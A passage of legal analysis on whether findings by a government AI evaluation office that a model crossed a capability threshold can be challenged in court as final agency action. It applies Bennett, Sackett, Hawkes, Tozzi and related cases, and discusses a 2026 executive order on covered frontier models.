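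A routine annual re-test should not prevent finality, because the office would have reached a complete conclusion for this year and would reach another next year. A re-test of an updated model should not prevent it either. If the developer retrains the model in May and the office tests the new version in June, the June result concerns different weights, and the March finding about the old version remains complete. The government would have a better argument against finality if the statute treated every version as the same model and had each new result replace the last one.

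An office might also keep promising another test so that no finding ever becomes final. In *Soundboard*, the majority noted that the association was not "trapped without recourse" by an agency that had postponed its decision indefinitely, which suggests that courts might treat a party that was trapped in this way differently. But *Jake's Fireworks* and *Sayegh* show that courts can tolerate a long wait with no fixed end.

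If the office refuses a developer's request for a re-test, the developer usually cannot challenge that refusal as a new decision. Courts normally cannot review an agency's refusal to reconsider unless the agency has reopened the question. In the D.C. Circuit's *Murphy v. Driscoll* (2026), James Murphy sued over decisions from 2011 and 2015 after the six-year deadline for each had passed. He relied on a further decision in 2023, but the court held that the agency had not reopened the question then. If the office reruns the tests and reaches a fresh conclusion, the developer could argue that the office has reopened the matter and that a new deadline applies. Letting the original deadline pass in the hope of a re-test would be risky.

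### The finding that permits a later order

In the third version of the invented example, the 1 March letter creates no new duties but gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to restrict the model. Whether the office has finished deciding depends largely on which decision the court looks at.

The government would say that the statute sets up a single process for deciding whether to restrict a model, which the finding opens and the Secretary's order would complete. The government could cite *Sayegh*, where the process ran through several parts of the executive branch and the later stages were on hold. It could also cite Judge Rogers's opinion in *State of California v. EPA* (2019). The EPA had announced that it would reconsider greenhouse gas standards for cars from model years 2022 to 2025 and hold a rulemaking that might change them. The D.C. Circuit held that the announcement was not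 final action under the Clean Air Act. The government would argue that here, too, an official has said that a change may come but has not yet made it.

The developer would reply that the office had one question to answer and has answered it. The Secretary must decide a different question, whether a model with these abilities should be restricted. In *Standard Oil*, the FTC still had to hold a hearing on the same violation it had reason to believe had occurred, and in *Reliable* the staff had not even made their preliminary determination. The developer's case differs from both if the director has signed a definite finding, the statute provides no further hearing on the model's abilities, and the Secretary must accept the result. The developer could also point out that the Secretary might never issue an order.

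On this condition, the developer has the better argument if the finding binds the Secretary, and the government does if the Secretary can reject the finding or order new tests. The Court's main reason in *Dalton* concerns the legal consequences of a report more than whether the people who wrote it had finished deciding, so the case is less of an obstacle here than it might seem. If the statute does not say whether the finding binds the Secretary, both sides would have to argue about what Congress meant, and the office's own conduct could then matter. It would be harder for the government to say that the office is still deciding if the director has signed the finding, closed the file and moved the testers on to another model.

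## Whether legal consequences follow from the finding

To meet *Bennett*'s second condition, an agency's action must determine rights or obligations or have other legal consequences, which even a completed decision may not do. For a capability threshold finding, a lawyer can compare the law that applied to the developer the day before the finding with the law that applied the day after. If the office's letter did not change what the developer may do, must do or would owe for disobeying, it probably fails the condition.

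### When a finding changes what another agency may do

*Bennett* concerned two endangered fish species, the Lost River sucker and the shortnose sucker, in a federal irrigation project in northern California and southern Oregon. In 1992 the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the project, notified the Fish and Wildlife Service that its operations might affect the fish. The Service answered with a "biological opinion", an expert report that the Endangered Species Act requires in such cases. The Service concluded that the project was likely to jeopardise both species and that the Bureau could avoid this by measures such as keeping two reservoirs above minimum levels. The Bureau said it would comply. Two irrigation districts and the operators of two ranches, who expected to get less water, sued over the opinion.

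The government argued that the opinion was not final because it did not settle how much water anyone would get. The Bureau could legally reject the Service's advice, and even if it accepted the minimum levels, it could still choose how to share out the remaining water. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The opinion included a statement that worked as a permit, allowing the Bureau to harm some of the fish as long as it followed the Service's conditions. Anyone who knowingly harmed them without that protection risked civil fines of up to $25,000 per violation, or a criminal fine of up to $50,000 and a year in prison. Ignoring the opinion could therefore expose the Bureau to these penalties, so the opinion had altered "the legal regime" that governed it.

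In *Bennett*, the biological opinion changed the Bureau's legal position, but the people who sued were its water customers. A developer could rely on this in the version of the invented example where the finding permits a later order, because the office's letter gave the Secretary of Commerce a new power. The government would again cite *Dalton*, and could add that the biological opinion limited what the Bureau could safely do, whereas the letter leaves the Secretary free to do nothing. The developer's argument would be stronger if the statute limited that freedom, for instance by requiring the Secretary either to impose a restriction or to publish reasons for not imposing one.

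### When an order adds duties and penalties

Michael and Chantell Sackett owned a two-thirds-acre lot near Priest Lake in Idaho and had filled part of it with dirt and rock to build a house. In a compliance order, the EPA concluded that the lot contained wetlands covered by the Clean Water Act and that the Sacketts had broken the Act by filling them without a permit. The order required them to restore the land immediately under an EPA plan and to give the agency access to the site and their records. The Sacketts did not believe that the Act covered their lot and asked the EPA for a hearing, but the agency refused.

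In *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Sacketts could sue over the EPA's compliance order. The order satisfied both halves of *Bennett*'s second condition. It determined obligations because it required the Sacketts to restore their land and open their records. It also had legal consequences beyond those obligations. The Clean Water Act allowed a civil penalty of up to $37,500 a day for the original violation, and the government's position was that disobeying the order could double that. The order also made a permit much harder to get, because the Army Corps of Engineers would not process an application for land under such an order unless doing so was "clearly appropriate".

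The government pointed out that the EPA could not enforce the order itself and would have to go to court. Justice Scalia replied that the APA allows review of all final agency action, whether or not the action carries a sanction that takes effect by itself. The government also warned that the EPA would issue fewer compliance orders if recipients could challenge them. Scalia accepted that this might happen but said the same was true of any reviewable action, and he called the APA's presumption in favour of review "a repudiation of the principle that efficiency of regulation conquers all". An AI office would probably argue similarly that lawsuits would slow its response to dangerous models, but it would need a statute that limited review.

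The Court let the Sacketts dispute whether the Act covered their land, but Justice Ginsburg, who joined the opinion, thought it left open whether they could also challenge the terms of the restoration order before the EPA enforced it. A developer's claim that its model never crossed the threshold resembles the Sacketts' main claim, since both deny that the statute applies. An objection that the office had demanded excessive security measures would raise the question she thought the Court had left open.

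### The letter that triggers duties

In the duty-triggering version of the invented example, the developer's new security and reporting duties resemble the Sacketts' duties to restore their land and open their records. The penalty is much larger. At $1 million a day, a developer that changed nothing could owe up to $184 million by the end of August. If the office has finished deciding, a court following *Sackett* should find this letter final without much difficulty.

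The government's best reply would be that Congress imposed the duties and the letter merely reported a fact. Whether this works depends on the wording of the statute. If the duties apply to "a model that the office has found to have crossed the threshold", they begin as soon as the office signs the letter. The finding has then changed the developer's obligations, even though Congress wrote the list of duties.

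If the statute instead imposes the duties on "a model that has crossed the threshold", the model's real abilities determine whether the developer has duties, and the developer may have had them for months before the office tested the model. The letter records the office's opinion on a question that a court would later have to decide. Like the owners in *Hawkes*, the developer would need to point to some other legal effect, such as a higher penalty for ignoring the letter or the loss of a legal protection.

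### When a finding withholds protection

Peat mining companies wanted to expand onto about 530 acres of boggy land in north-west Minnesota. The Corps issued an "approved jurisdictional determination", its official decision that the land contained waters covered by the Clean Water Act. It based this on a "significant nexus" between wetlands there and the Red River of the North, 120 miles away. The Act already prohibited discharging material into covered waters without a permit. The determination did not add to that prohibition, order the companies to do anything or raise the fine for violations. If the Corps was right about the land, mining it without a permit would have been unlawful even without the determination.

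*Advancing Judicial Review*, an article in the Cato Supreme Court Review, recounts that the Fifth Circuit found no legal consequences in a similar case, *Belle Co. v. Army Corps of Engineers*, before the Eighth Circuit ruled 2–1 for the peat companies. The Supreme Court agreed with the Eighth Circuit in 2016.

Chief Justice Roberts considered what would have followed if the Corps had reached the opposite conclusion. A negative determination gives the owner a five-year safe harbour from civil enforcement by the government, as Justia's summary of the decision, *Army Corps of Eng’rs v. Hawkes Co*, explains. A memorandum of agreement between the Corps and the EPA made the determination binding on both agencies. Private citizens could still sue over continuing pollution, but the safe harbour reduced the owner's possible liability. A positive determination therefore has the legal consequence of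 denying the owner that protection, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Victory for Regulated Community, U.S. Supreme Court Allows Review*.

The companies' alternatives were expensive. Kent Recycling (2015), a landowner that had lost in the Fifth Circuit, told the Supreme Court in a brief that an owner could abandon the project, seek a permit at an average cost of more than $270,000, or go ahead without one and risk imprisonment and fines of $37,500 a day. Manatt's *Supreme Court Allows Challenges to Section 404 Jurisdictional Determinations*, another law firm's account, puts the time for a permit at one to two years and the cost at $30,000 to $270,000. The Corps had also asked the peat companies for studies that would have cost a further $100,000.

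After the case returned to Minnesota, a federal judge threw out the determination and barred the Corps from exercising its Clean Water Act powers over the area, according to E&E News' *Judge rules for peat miner in high-profile permit battle*. The company won this ruling without first paying a fine or completing a permit application.

### The agencies' agreement and the older pragmatic approach

The justices agreed on the result in *Hawkes* but disagreed about how much it depended on the agencies' memorandum of agreement. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* reports that Justice Kagan called the memorandum "central to the disposition of this case", because the safe harbour was the legal consequence that satisfied *Bennett*. Justice Ginsburg would not have relied on the memorandum, because the parties had said little about it in their briefs. She thought it was enough that the determination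 was definitive and had an "immediate and practical impact".

Justice Kennedy, writing for himself and Justices Thomas and Alito, was more concerned about the Clean Water Act itself. He called its reach "notoriously unclear" and its consequences for landowners "crushing", according to Marquette Law School's *Justice Kennedy Criticizes “Notoriously Unclear” and “Ominous” Scope* (2016). He also noted the government's view that the memorandum did not bind the EPA and that the agencies could revoke it. If they did, landowners might lose the protection the Court had relied on.

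Hopper (2016), in *Does Hawkes turn on an agreement between the Corps and EPA?*, denied that revoking the agreement would undermine the decision. He was a lawyer for the peat company, so he had an interest in a broad reading. The Court's opinion partly supports that reading, because Roberts gave a second argument, but every justice except Ginsburg joined the passage about the agreement. A developer whose statute offers no safe harbour should therefore expect the government to argue that its case differs from *Hawkes*. SCOTUSblog's *Narrow loss for the government in Clean Water Act finality case* also described *Hawkes* as a case that the Court could decide narrowly, leaving harder issues for later.

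Roberts's second argument came from *Frozen Food Express v. United States*, a 1956 trucking case. The Interstate Commerce Commission had listed which farm products it thought truckers could carry without its permission and which they could not. The list just gave notice of how the Commission read the statute, and it would affect a trucker only if someone later brought a case. The Supreme Court allowed immediate review anyway, because the list warned truckers that they risked criminal penalties if they carried the other products without permission. Roberts called this a "pragmatic" approach to finality and said that the Corps's determination gave landowners a similar warning.

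This argument would help a developer under a statute that applies to any model above the threshold. The office's letter would warn the developer that continuing as before could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the developer would not have to show that it had lost a safe harbour. But the argument could also extend to the many letters in which agencies tell companies that they may be breaking the law, since the recipients face penalties too. *Hawkes* did not settle whether a definitive warning is enough without the loss of a safe harbour.

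### Why waiting for enforcement is not an adequate remedy

Section 704 also requires a developer that proves finality to show that it has "no other adequate remedy in a court". The government could say that the developer already has a remedy, because the developer can defend against any later penalty suit by arguing that the model did not cross the threshold.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Sackett*. The couple could have disputed the EPA's findings in an enforcement case, but only the EPA could start one, and their possible liability grew by $75,000 for each day it waited. The government also suggested that they apply to the Corps for a permit and sue if it refused. The Court answered that suing over one agency's refusal is not ordinarily an adequate remedy for action another agency has already taken.

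The Court could not give the same answer in *Hawkes* because the Corps was responsible for both the determination and the permit. It held that owners need not wait for enforcement when waiting risks "serious criminal and civil penalties". It also held that the permit process was too long and costly to be an adequate alternative and would not change the Corps's conclusion about the land. The government argued that the Act did not require the Corps to issue determinations, so owners were better off than if it had issued none. Manatt reports that the Court was unimpressed by the suggestion that owners should "count their blessings". An AI office that tests models as a voluntary service could make the same argument, but should expect the same response if its findings have legal effects.

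In the duty-triggering version, the developer can't make the government sue, and its possible liability grows by $1 million for each day the government doesn't. Applying for an exemption would not help much if the finding stayed in force while the office considered the application. The result could be different if penalties did not accrue until a court had ruled, because waiting would then cost much less. A separate right to appeal the finding in court would probably be an adequate remedy, and the developer would have to use it.

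### Legal and practical consequences in the D.C. Circuit

The D.C. Circuit reads the word "pragmatic" in *Hawkes* narrowly, so not every harm that a finding causes a developer will count. Its leading decision concerns a regulatory threshold. Under the Clean Air Act, a facility that can emit 10 tons a year of one listed toxic pollutant, or 25 tons of several combined, is a "major source" and must meet strict emission limits. Smaller facilities face lighter rules or none. In 1995 a senior EPA official wrote that once a facility had become a major source and its first compliance date had passed, it would always remain one. In 2018 another senior official, William Wehrum, reversed this policy in a four-page memorandum that let a facility leave the strict category as soon as it accepted an enforceable limit below the threshold.

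California and several environmental groups sued. In *California Communities Against Toxics v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019), the D.C. Circuit found that the EPA had plainly finished deciding but held, 2–1, that the memorandum had no direct legal consequences. The EPA conceded that neither it nor any facility could rely on the memorandum in a permit proceeding. State permit offices could ignore it without penalty, and every existing permit stayed in force until someone changed it. The Act also gave states and the public a way to challenge individual permits in court.

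Wilkins explained that a court conducting a pragmatic inquiry should identify the concrete consequences that the relevant statutes and regulations attach to the agency's action, rather than appeal to common sense. He read *Hawkes*, *Sackett* and *Frozen Food Express* in this way, because in each case a person who ignored the agency risked penalties under a particular statute.

He also relied on *Valero Energy Corporation v. EPA*, which the court had decided two months earlier. The court held that an EPA document interpreting a statute was not final. The document imposed no obligations and did not force anyone to choose between costly compliance and the risk of a penalty. The EPA accepted that the document had no legal authority of its own, and companies could challenge any later action that relied on the same interpretation.

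Judge Rogers, dissenting in *California Communities*, thought the memorandum had changed the legal position because it bound EPA staff and assured facilities of the agency's support. She relied on *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), where the court held that guidance on monitoring emissions was final. The majority distinguished that case because the guidance had required states to take specific steps and because the EPA had not denied that states were using it to demand stricter monitoring. An opinion that the D.C. Circuit (2020) published the following January also contains the complaint that the majority's holding "flies in the face of precedent".

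A developer suing in Washington should therefore start with the statute and any regulations under it. Cancelled contracts will not meet the second condition, but a rule requiring another official to treat the finding as conclusive might. The office's later conduct could also matter. If licensing officials began citing the March letter as their only reason for refusing applications, the finding would look more like the guidance in *Appalachian Power*. Wilkins also warned against classifying an agency's action by comparing it with superficially similar actions in earlier cases, because different statutes usually govern them. The strength of an argument that a capability finding is like a wetlands determination therefore depends on how similar the two statutes are.

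### Notices that make a later violation wilful

Some statutes reserve their heaviest penalties for people who break the law knowingly or wilfully. An official letter can make it much harder for the recipient to claim ignorance later. The D.C. Circuit has considered whether this effect is enough to make a letter final.

In *Rhea Lana, Inc. v. Department of Labor* (2016), the D.C. Circuit held that a letter from the Labor Department was final agency action, which the company could challenge in court. The company ran sales of second-hand children's goods with the help of people who were selling their own items, and it treated these helpers as volunteers. The department's letter said that they were employees who had to be paid wages, and warned of penalties for repeated or wilful violations. Under the department's regulations, an employer acts knowingly if a responsible official has told it that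 its conduct is unlawful. The letter therefore exposed the company to the penalty for wilful violations if it kept treating the helpers as volunteers.

The court reached the opposite result in *Ipsen Biopharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Azar* (2019). The federal agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had sent a drug maker a letter rejecting its method of calculating the rebates it owed on one drug. The company argued that the letter increased its risk of penalties for knowingly reporting false information. The court did not accept that the letter had the same legal effect as the one in *Rhea Lana*, and held that the letter was not final.

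Under an AI statute, a finding might or might not have legal consequences. Suppose the statute applies to any model above the threshold and sets a penalty of $100,000 a day, rising to $1 million for wilful violations. If a regulation treats a letter from the office as proof of knowledge, the letter of 1 March exposes the developer to ten times the penalty, and *Rhea Lana* is a good precedent for the developer. Without such a regulation, the letter might only be evidence for a later trial, where the developer could still argue that it honestly relied on its own tests. The government would then say that *Ipsen* applies.

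### Penalties that need a trial

Congress has a constitutional reason to bar the collection of penalties under an AI statute until after a trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury trial in such cases. On 4 June 2026, the Court upheld a different arrangement by eight votes to one.

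The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) describes the case, in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered mobile phone companies to pay penalties over their handling of customers' location data, including about $57 million from AT&T and $47 million from Verizon. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue and must prove its case from the beginning, before a jury if the company wants one. In the meantime, the company owes no interest or extra penalty for not paying, and the FCC cannot use the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. The Court held that the order's "only legal effect" is to let the Justice Department sue.

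Government lawyers will probably quote that phrase against developers, because it sounds as if the order fails *Bennett*'s second condition. 600 Camp's *Not So Fast, Mr. Jarkesy* (2026), a legal blog post, quotes a passage that is even more useful to them, in which the Court said that a forfeiture order "does not determine legal rights". But the Court was deciding when the companies were entitled to a jury, not applying the APA's finality rule. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) calls the orders non-final in its title, yet also notes that a recipient may go to a court of appeals instead of waiting for the Justice Department to sue. AT&T and Verizon both did so after paying. The ruling therefore does not establish that a company must wait for the government to sue before any court can review the order.

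*Sackett* also shows that an agency order can be final even if the agency must sue to enforce it. The EPA could not collect penalties from the Sacketts without suing them, but its order was final because it required them to act and, according to the government, increased the daily penalty they might owe. An FCC forfeiture order, by contrast, sets a fixed penalty for past conduct, and that penalty does not grow while the company waits.

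An AI office might issue both kinds of decision. If it assessed a $5 million penalty for a report the developer failed to file in January, and the penalty could not be collected without a full trial, the government could reasonably rely on *AT&T*. The letter of 1 March is closer to *Sackett*, because its duties begin at once and each day of disobedience adds to the amount a jury could eventually make the developer pay.

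Whether the finding has legal consequences also depends on how it is treated at trial. In *AT&T* the FCC's factual conclusions had no effect in the later case. If an AI statute required the jury to decide afresh whether the model had crossed the threshold, the government could argue that the office's finding had not settled the question. If the jury had to accept the finding, its legal consequences would be obvious, but the developer could object that the office had decided a question that belonged to the jury. To rule on that objection, a court would first have to decide whether the Seventh Amendment applied to penalties of this kind. A drafter who tries to avoid the objection by making the finding less binding at trial may also make it harder to challenge early.

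Justice Thomas, the only dissenter, was troubled that the companies had paid believing in good faith that the orders were compulsory. Mayer Brown notes that the orders were worded as requiring payment. A developer can make the same mistake with an official letter about its model, so its lawyers should check whether the statute gives the letter the legal force its wording suggests.

### Whether a negative finding would bind the government

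*Hawkes* is most useful to a developer when the statute applies to every model that has crossed the threshold, whether or not the office has tested it. The office's letter then resembles the Corps's determination, because it gives an official answer to a question on which liability already depends. To use all of Roberts's reasoning, the developer also has to show that a finding that its model had not crossed the threshold would have protected it. If duties begin only when the office makes a finding, the developer can rely on *Sackett* and does not need a safe harbour.

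Congress could make it easy to show that legal consequences follow from a finding. The statute might say that for one year after a finding that a model is below the threshold, the government may not seek penalties against the developer for relying on that finding. A finding that the model meets the threshold would deny the developer that year of protection. It should not matter that the developer had never had the protection, since the peat companies in *Hawkes* had never had theirs.

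If the statute does not mention negative findings, the developer will find it harder to use one as a defense. A letter placing the model below the threshold would be good evidence that the developer had acted honestly, and officials might be reluctant to sue after sending it. But courts rarely stop the federal government from enforcing a statute because one of its officials gave mistaken advice. A court would probably want a regulation or a formal agreement that made the negative finding binding. Protection can also depend on details such as who gave the advice. The FTC's rules in *Soundboard* protect companies that rely on the Commission's advice but not those that rely on its staff's.

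The protection would also have to bind the officials who could sue. In *Hawkes* the memorandum covered the Corps and the EPA, the two agencies that enforced the Act. If the Model Evaluation Office promised not to act against models it had found to be below the threshold, but the Secretary of Commerce could still ask the Justice Department to seek penalties, the promise would give the developer little protection. A court might then conclude that a positive finding took away no safe harbour. An agreement among all three bodies would help the developer, though Kennedy's concern that agencies can revoke such agreements would still apply.

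An AI model's classification is also less likely than a wetland's to stay accurate for five years. A model that fails the research-automation test in March might pass it in June, with the same weights, because someone has written better software to run it. An office would therefore be unwise to promise protection for long, and might limit it to the version and tools that it tested. The analogy should still hold, because even ninety days of protection from a daily fine of $1 million would be a substantial legal benefit. The analogy would be weaker if the office could withdraw the protection whenever it changed its mind, because the developer would then have little to rely on.

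An office that wanted to avoid early lawsuits could issue only positive findings and tell every other developer that it had reached no conclusion. With no negative finding for comparison, a developer's argument that a positive finding had deprived it of a safe harbour would fail. But companies would have much less reason to submit their models for voluntary testing, because a good result would not give them legal protection.

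Without a safe harbour, the developer would have to rely on *Frozen Food Express* and the risk of penalties. The government would cite *Valero* and *California Communities*, but those cases concerned general interpretations of a statute that had not yet been applied to anyone. The office's letter applies the statute to a named model after testing it, much as the Corps applied the Clean Water Act to particular land. The developer would also have to spend heavily on security or risk penalties of $1 million a day, the kind of choice that the D.C. Circuit found missing in *Valero*. A court might well allow the suit on that basis, though this would extend *Hawkes*.

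## Findings that only inform or warn

A finding that only informs or warns doesn't restrict a developer, but it can still cost the developer money. Customers may cancel contracts, insurers may raise their prices, and competitors may quote the finding in their sales material. People have sued over this kind of harm after official reports on second-hand smoke, a plane crash, a chemical in drinking water and the cancer risk from dioxin. Only the dioxin challengers persuaded an appeals court to consider their objections, and they succeeded mainly because other regulations relied on the report, not because of lost sales.

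### The report on second-hand smoke

In January 1993 the EPA classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and blamed it for about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. Tobacco companies sued. The agency had done the research under the Radon Act, a 1986 statute on indoor air, which required it to consult an advisory group that included industry. The companies complained that the EPA had kept a tobacco representative out of the group and that the agency's conclusions were arbitrary.

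A district judge in North Carolina accepted that the report imposed no legal obligations, but he let the case continue because the report was definitive and had immediate practical effects. In 1998 he ruled for the companies and vacated the report's first six chapters.

The Fourth Circuit ordered the dismissal of a challenge to an EPA report in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002). Both sides agreed that the EPA had finished deciding, so they disputed only whether the report had legal consequences. The Radon Act allowed the EPA to do research and publish it, but not to carry out "any regulatory program". The court concluded that Congress had denied the report any legal effect.

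The companies pointed out that others had acted on the report. The General Services Administration (GSA) had relied on it in part when it banned smoking in the federal vehicles it manages. The court replied that the GSA had been free to ignore the report, just as the President had been free to ignore the recommendations in *Franklin* and *Dalton*. The companies chose not to challenge the GSA's ban, although the government told the court that it might not have objected to such a suit.

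The judges also worried that if pressure on third parties were enough to allow a lawsuit, people could sue over almost anything the government published. They did not doubt the harm, and wrote that the report's practical consequences were "great and affect the livelihood of thousands". They called the exclusion of the tobacco industry from the advisory group "unexplained". The companies therefore lost the judgment they had won over a procedural violation, although the appeals court never said the violation had not happened.

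The Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief supporting the companies, argued that the government can severely damage a business by declaring that its product causes cancer, and should have to defend the declaration in court (Washington Legal Foundation's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA*). The objection has some force, because a company can challenge a later government ban but has no such option when its customers stop buying.

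### A plane crash and a drinking-water chemical

In 2006 a private plane crashed near an airport in Indiana, killing the pilot, Georgina Joshi, and her four passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate aviation, concluded that Joshi had most likely caused the crash. Her father hired an engineering firm, which concluded that another aircraft had probably forced her to take evasive action. The Board considered the firm's work, found the methods flawed and refused to change its own conclusion.

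In *Joshi v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2015), the D.C. Circuit held that it could not review the Board's reports. The aviation statute allowed review only of the Board's final orders, and the court used the same two conditions as in *Bennett* to decide whether the reports qualified. The father who brought the case had alleged reputational, financial and emotional harm, but the court classed these as practical consequences, not legal ones.

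The D.C. Circuit relied partly on a rule that bars the use of the Board's accident reports as evidence in civil lawsuits. An AI statute might not contain such a rule, in which case a person injured by a model could sue the developer and cite the office's finding to show that it knew what the model could do. That probably wouldn't make the finding final. The tobacco companies had also feared that the EPA's report would expose them to more liability, and the Fourth Circuit answered that no statute penalised anyone for disregarding the report.

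The father also challenged the Board's refusal to reconsider. The court agreed that the refusal completed the Board's decision on his new evidence, but held that the refusal had no more legal effect than the original reports. If a developer asked an office to withdraw a report-only finding and sued over the refusal, a court would probably reach the same conclusion.

Nine years later a chemical company tried to show that an advisory document had legal effects through the decisions of other officials. Chemours uses a substance called HFPO-DA to make polymers. In June 2022 the EPA published a health advisory stating that the substance would not harm people over a lifetime if its concentration in drinking water stayed at or below 10 nanograms per litre. Chemours gave three examples of what could follow:

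- The EPA could issue an emergency order if the chemical exceeded that level.
- Officials supervising the clean-up of a polluted site could adopt the level as their target.
- Utah already required applicants for permits to inject waste underground to meet standards that included those in EPA health advisories.

The Third Circuit's *The Chemours Company FC, LLC v. EPA* (2024) rejected all three. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, health advisories "are not regulations", and the EPA had no means of enforcing this one. An emergency order would have its own legal consequences. Clean-up officials could use an advisory "as appropriate" but did not have to. Utah had chosen on its own to write advisories into its permit rules. The court cited *Flue-Cured* with approval eight years after *Hawkes*, so the "pragmatic" approach in *Hawkes* has not obviously made it easier for people harmed by advice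 to challenge it in court.

The EPA issued a binding regulation for the chemical while the case was pending, but the suit still failed because Chemours had filed it too early.

### The carcinogen list that other rules relied on

Congress requires the Department of Health and Human Services to publish a list of substances that cause cancer or probably do. The department moved dioxin from the "reasonably anticipated" category to "known". Brevet Industries, which made plastic connectors for open heart surgery, was one of the companies that sued. More than 95 per cent of its sales depended on hospitals continuing to use PVC, a plastic that releases dioxin when it burns.

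In *Tozzi v. U.S. Department of Health & Human Services* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held that it could review the department's decision to upgrade a substance's listing in its report on carcinogens. The department had described the report as "for informational purposes only", and the court said this description might have decided the issue in the government's favor if nothing had contradicted it. But a listing triggered obligations under federal and state regulations. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required manufacturers to label every listed substance as a carcinogen. A statute also required the list, the department had published a summary of its decision in the Federal Register, and it could not remove a substance without repeating the full formal procedure.

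In this decision, the judges asked whether the listing had "legal effect" but did not cite *Bennett* or apply its two conditions. Their reasoning still fits the second condition well. It also fits *California Communities*, where the D.C. Circuit later insisted on consequences that come from particular statutes and regulations.

The court identified no regulation that gave Brevet itself a new duty. The legal effects fell on others, and Brevet was harmed because hospitals and cities turned against PVC. Similarly, the irrigation districts in *Bennett* sued over an opinion that changed a federal agency's legal position. A developer might therefore be able to challenge a finding that restricted only its customers, if it could show that it lost sales as a result.

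Lost sales mattered to standing in *Tozzi*. Brevet submitted resolutions against PVC from San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley, and announcements by large healthcare companies that they wanted to buy less of it. The court added that the word "carcinogen" was "inherently pejorative and damaging", which made economic harm much more likely. A finding that a model can automate AI research is harder to classify as damaging, because it might deter hospitals but attract software companies. The developer would need evidence of lost sales, such as cancellation letters that mention the finding.

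Brevet won the right to review but lost on the merits. It argued that the department's criteria required sufficient evidence from studies of human populations, and one of the department's scientific advisory boards had voted against the upgrade. The court deferred to the department's reading of its own criteria. In a later dispute over styrene, a federal district court also upheld the listing on its merits, according to ISHN's *Court rejects industry challenge to styrene inclusion in carcinogen report* (2013). The Supreme Court narrowed this kind of deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), but judges still tend to defer to agencies on technical questions. A developer could therefore get into court early and still lose because the judge defers to the testers.

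### When another rule relies on a finding

OSHA's labelling rule applied to a newly listed substance without any further decision. The GSA, by contrast, had to choose to ban smoking in its vehicles, and clean-up officials had to choose to adopt the EPA's figure for HFPO-DA. This difference, rather than the size of the harm, explains most of the results, since the tobacco companies had at least as much at stake as Brevet.

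Utah's permit rule is harder to explain. It appears to have applied the EPA's advisories automatically, much as OSHA's rule applied the carcinogen list. The Third Circuit treated Utah's decision to write the rule as the independent choice, but by that reasoning OSHA also made an independent choice when it wrote its rule. The court did not discuss *Tozzi*. If a state required extra security for every model that a federal office placed above a threshold, a developer would have a better chance of challenging the finding in Washington, where it can usually sue a federal agency, than in the Third Circuit.

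Congress barred the EPA from regulating under the Radon Act and barred the use of accident reports in civil lawsuits, but it intended the carcinogen list to be a resource for regulators. A drafter who wants an AI evaluation office to publish freely could copy the accident-report rule and bar the use of the office's findings in civil lawsuits. This would give developers some protection from later uses of a finding, but it would also weaken their argument for challenging it.

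The Federal Aviation Administration decides whether a proposed structure near an airport would be a hazard. These decisions are technically advisory, but the D.C. Circuit has treated them as final since 1979 because they directly affect proceedings before other agencies. For instance, the Federal Communications Commission relies on them when it considers whether to let a broadcaster build. In *Joshi* the court distinguished these decisions without questioning them. A developer could therefore argue that a finding can be final if the office makes it for another agency's use, even if that agency does not have to follow it. The government could cite *Dalton* and *California Communities* to reply that only a binding effect counts.

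### The "covered frontier model" label

The NSA Director's role under the June 2026 executive order could raise this dispute. Under Section 3, officials must determine the threshold at which a model "should be designated" a covered frontier model, and the Director makes "such a determination". This leaves some doubt about whether the Director only sets the threshold or also decides which models have crossed it. Only a decision about a named model would resemble an order under the APA.

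The White House made the next steps voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. They can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can help choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

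The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government. That alone would not defeat an APA suit, because the developer would be relying on the Act and not on the order. It does make the suit harder, because the government could argue that neither Congress nor the President has supplied a standard for a court to judge the Director's choice by.

Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises. Elsewhere the order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose its export licence requirement on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

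### What happened after the order

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over it with companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join without having seen its terms.

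Axios' *Scoop* (2026) soon reported, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excludes open models. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". In September another report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), said that people involved still did not know how to identify a covered model. One of them said the government was in effect telling companies that they would know one when they were building it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the things outsiders could not establish.

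None of this reporting names a model that the NSA Director has designated. There could still have been a designation, because the benchmarking process is classified and officials can share their assessments privately with developers. If customers never learn of a designation, it cannot drive them away, and the developer might lack even the commercial injury that Brevet used to establish standing.

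Whether the scheme is voluntary in practice is a separate dispute. In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that it is voluntary "in name only". Conner's main evidence, besides the export restrictions on Anthropic, is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had requested this. Twelve days later the press reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. In June, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the arrangement an involuntary preapproval system.

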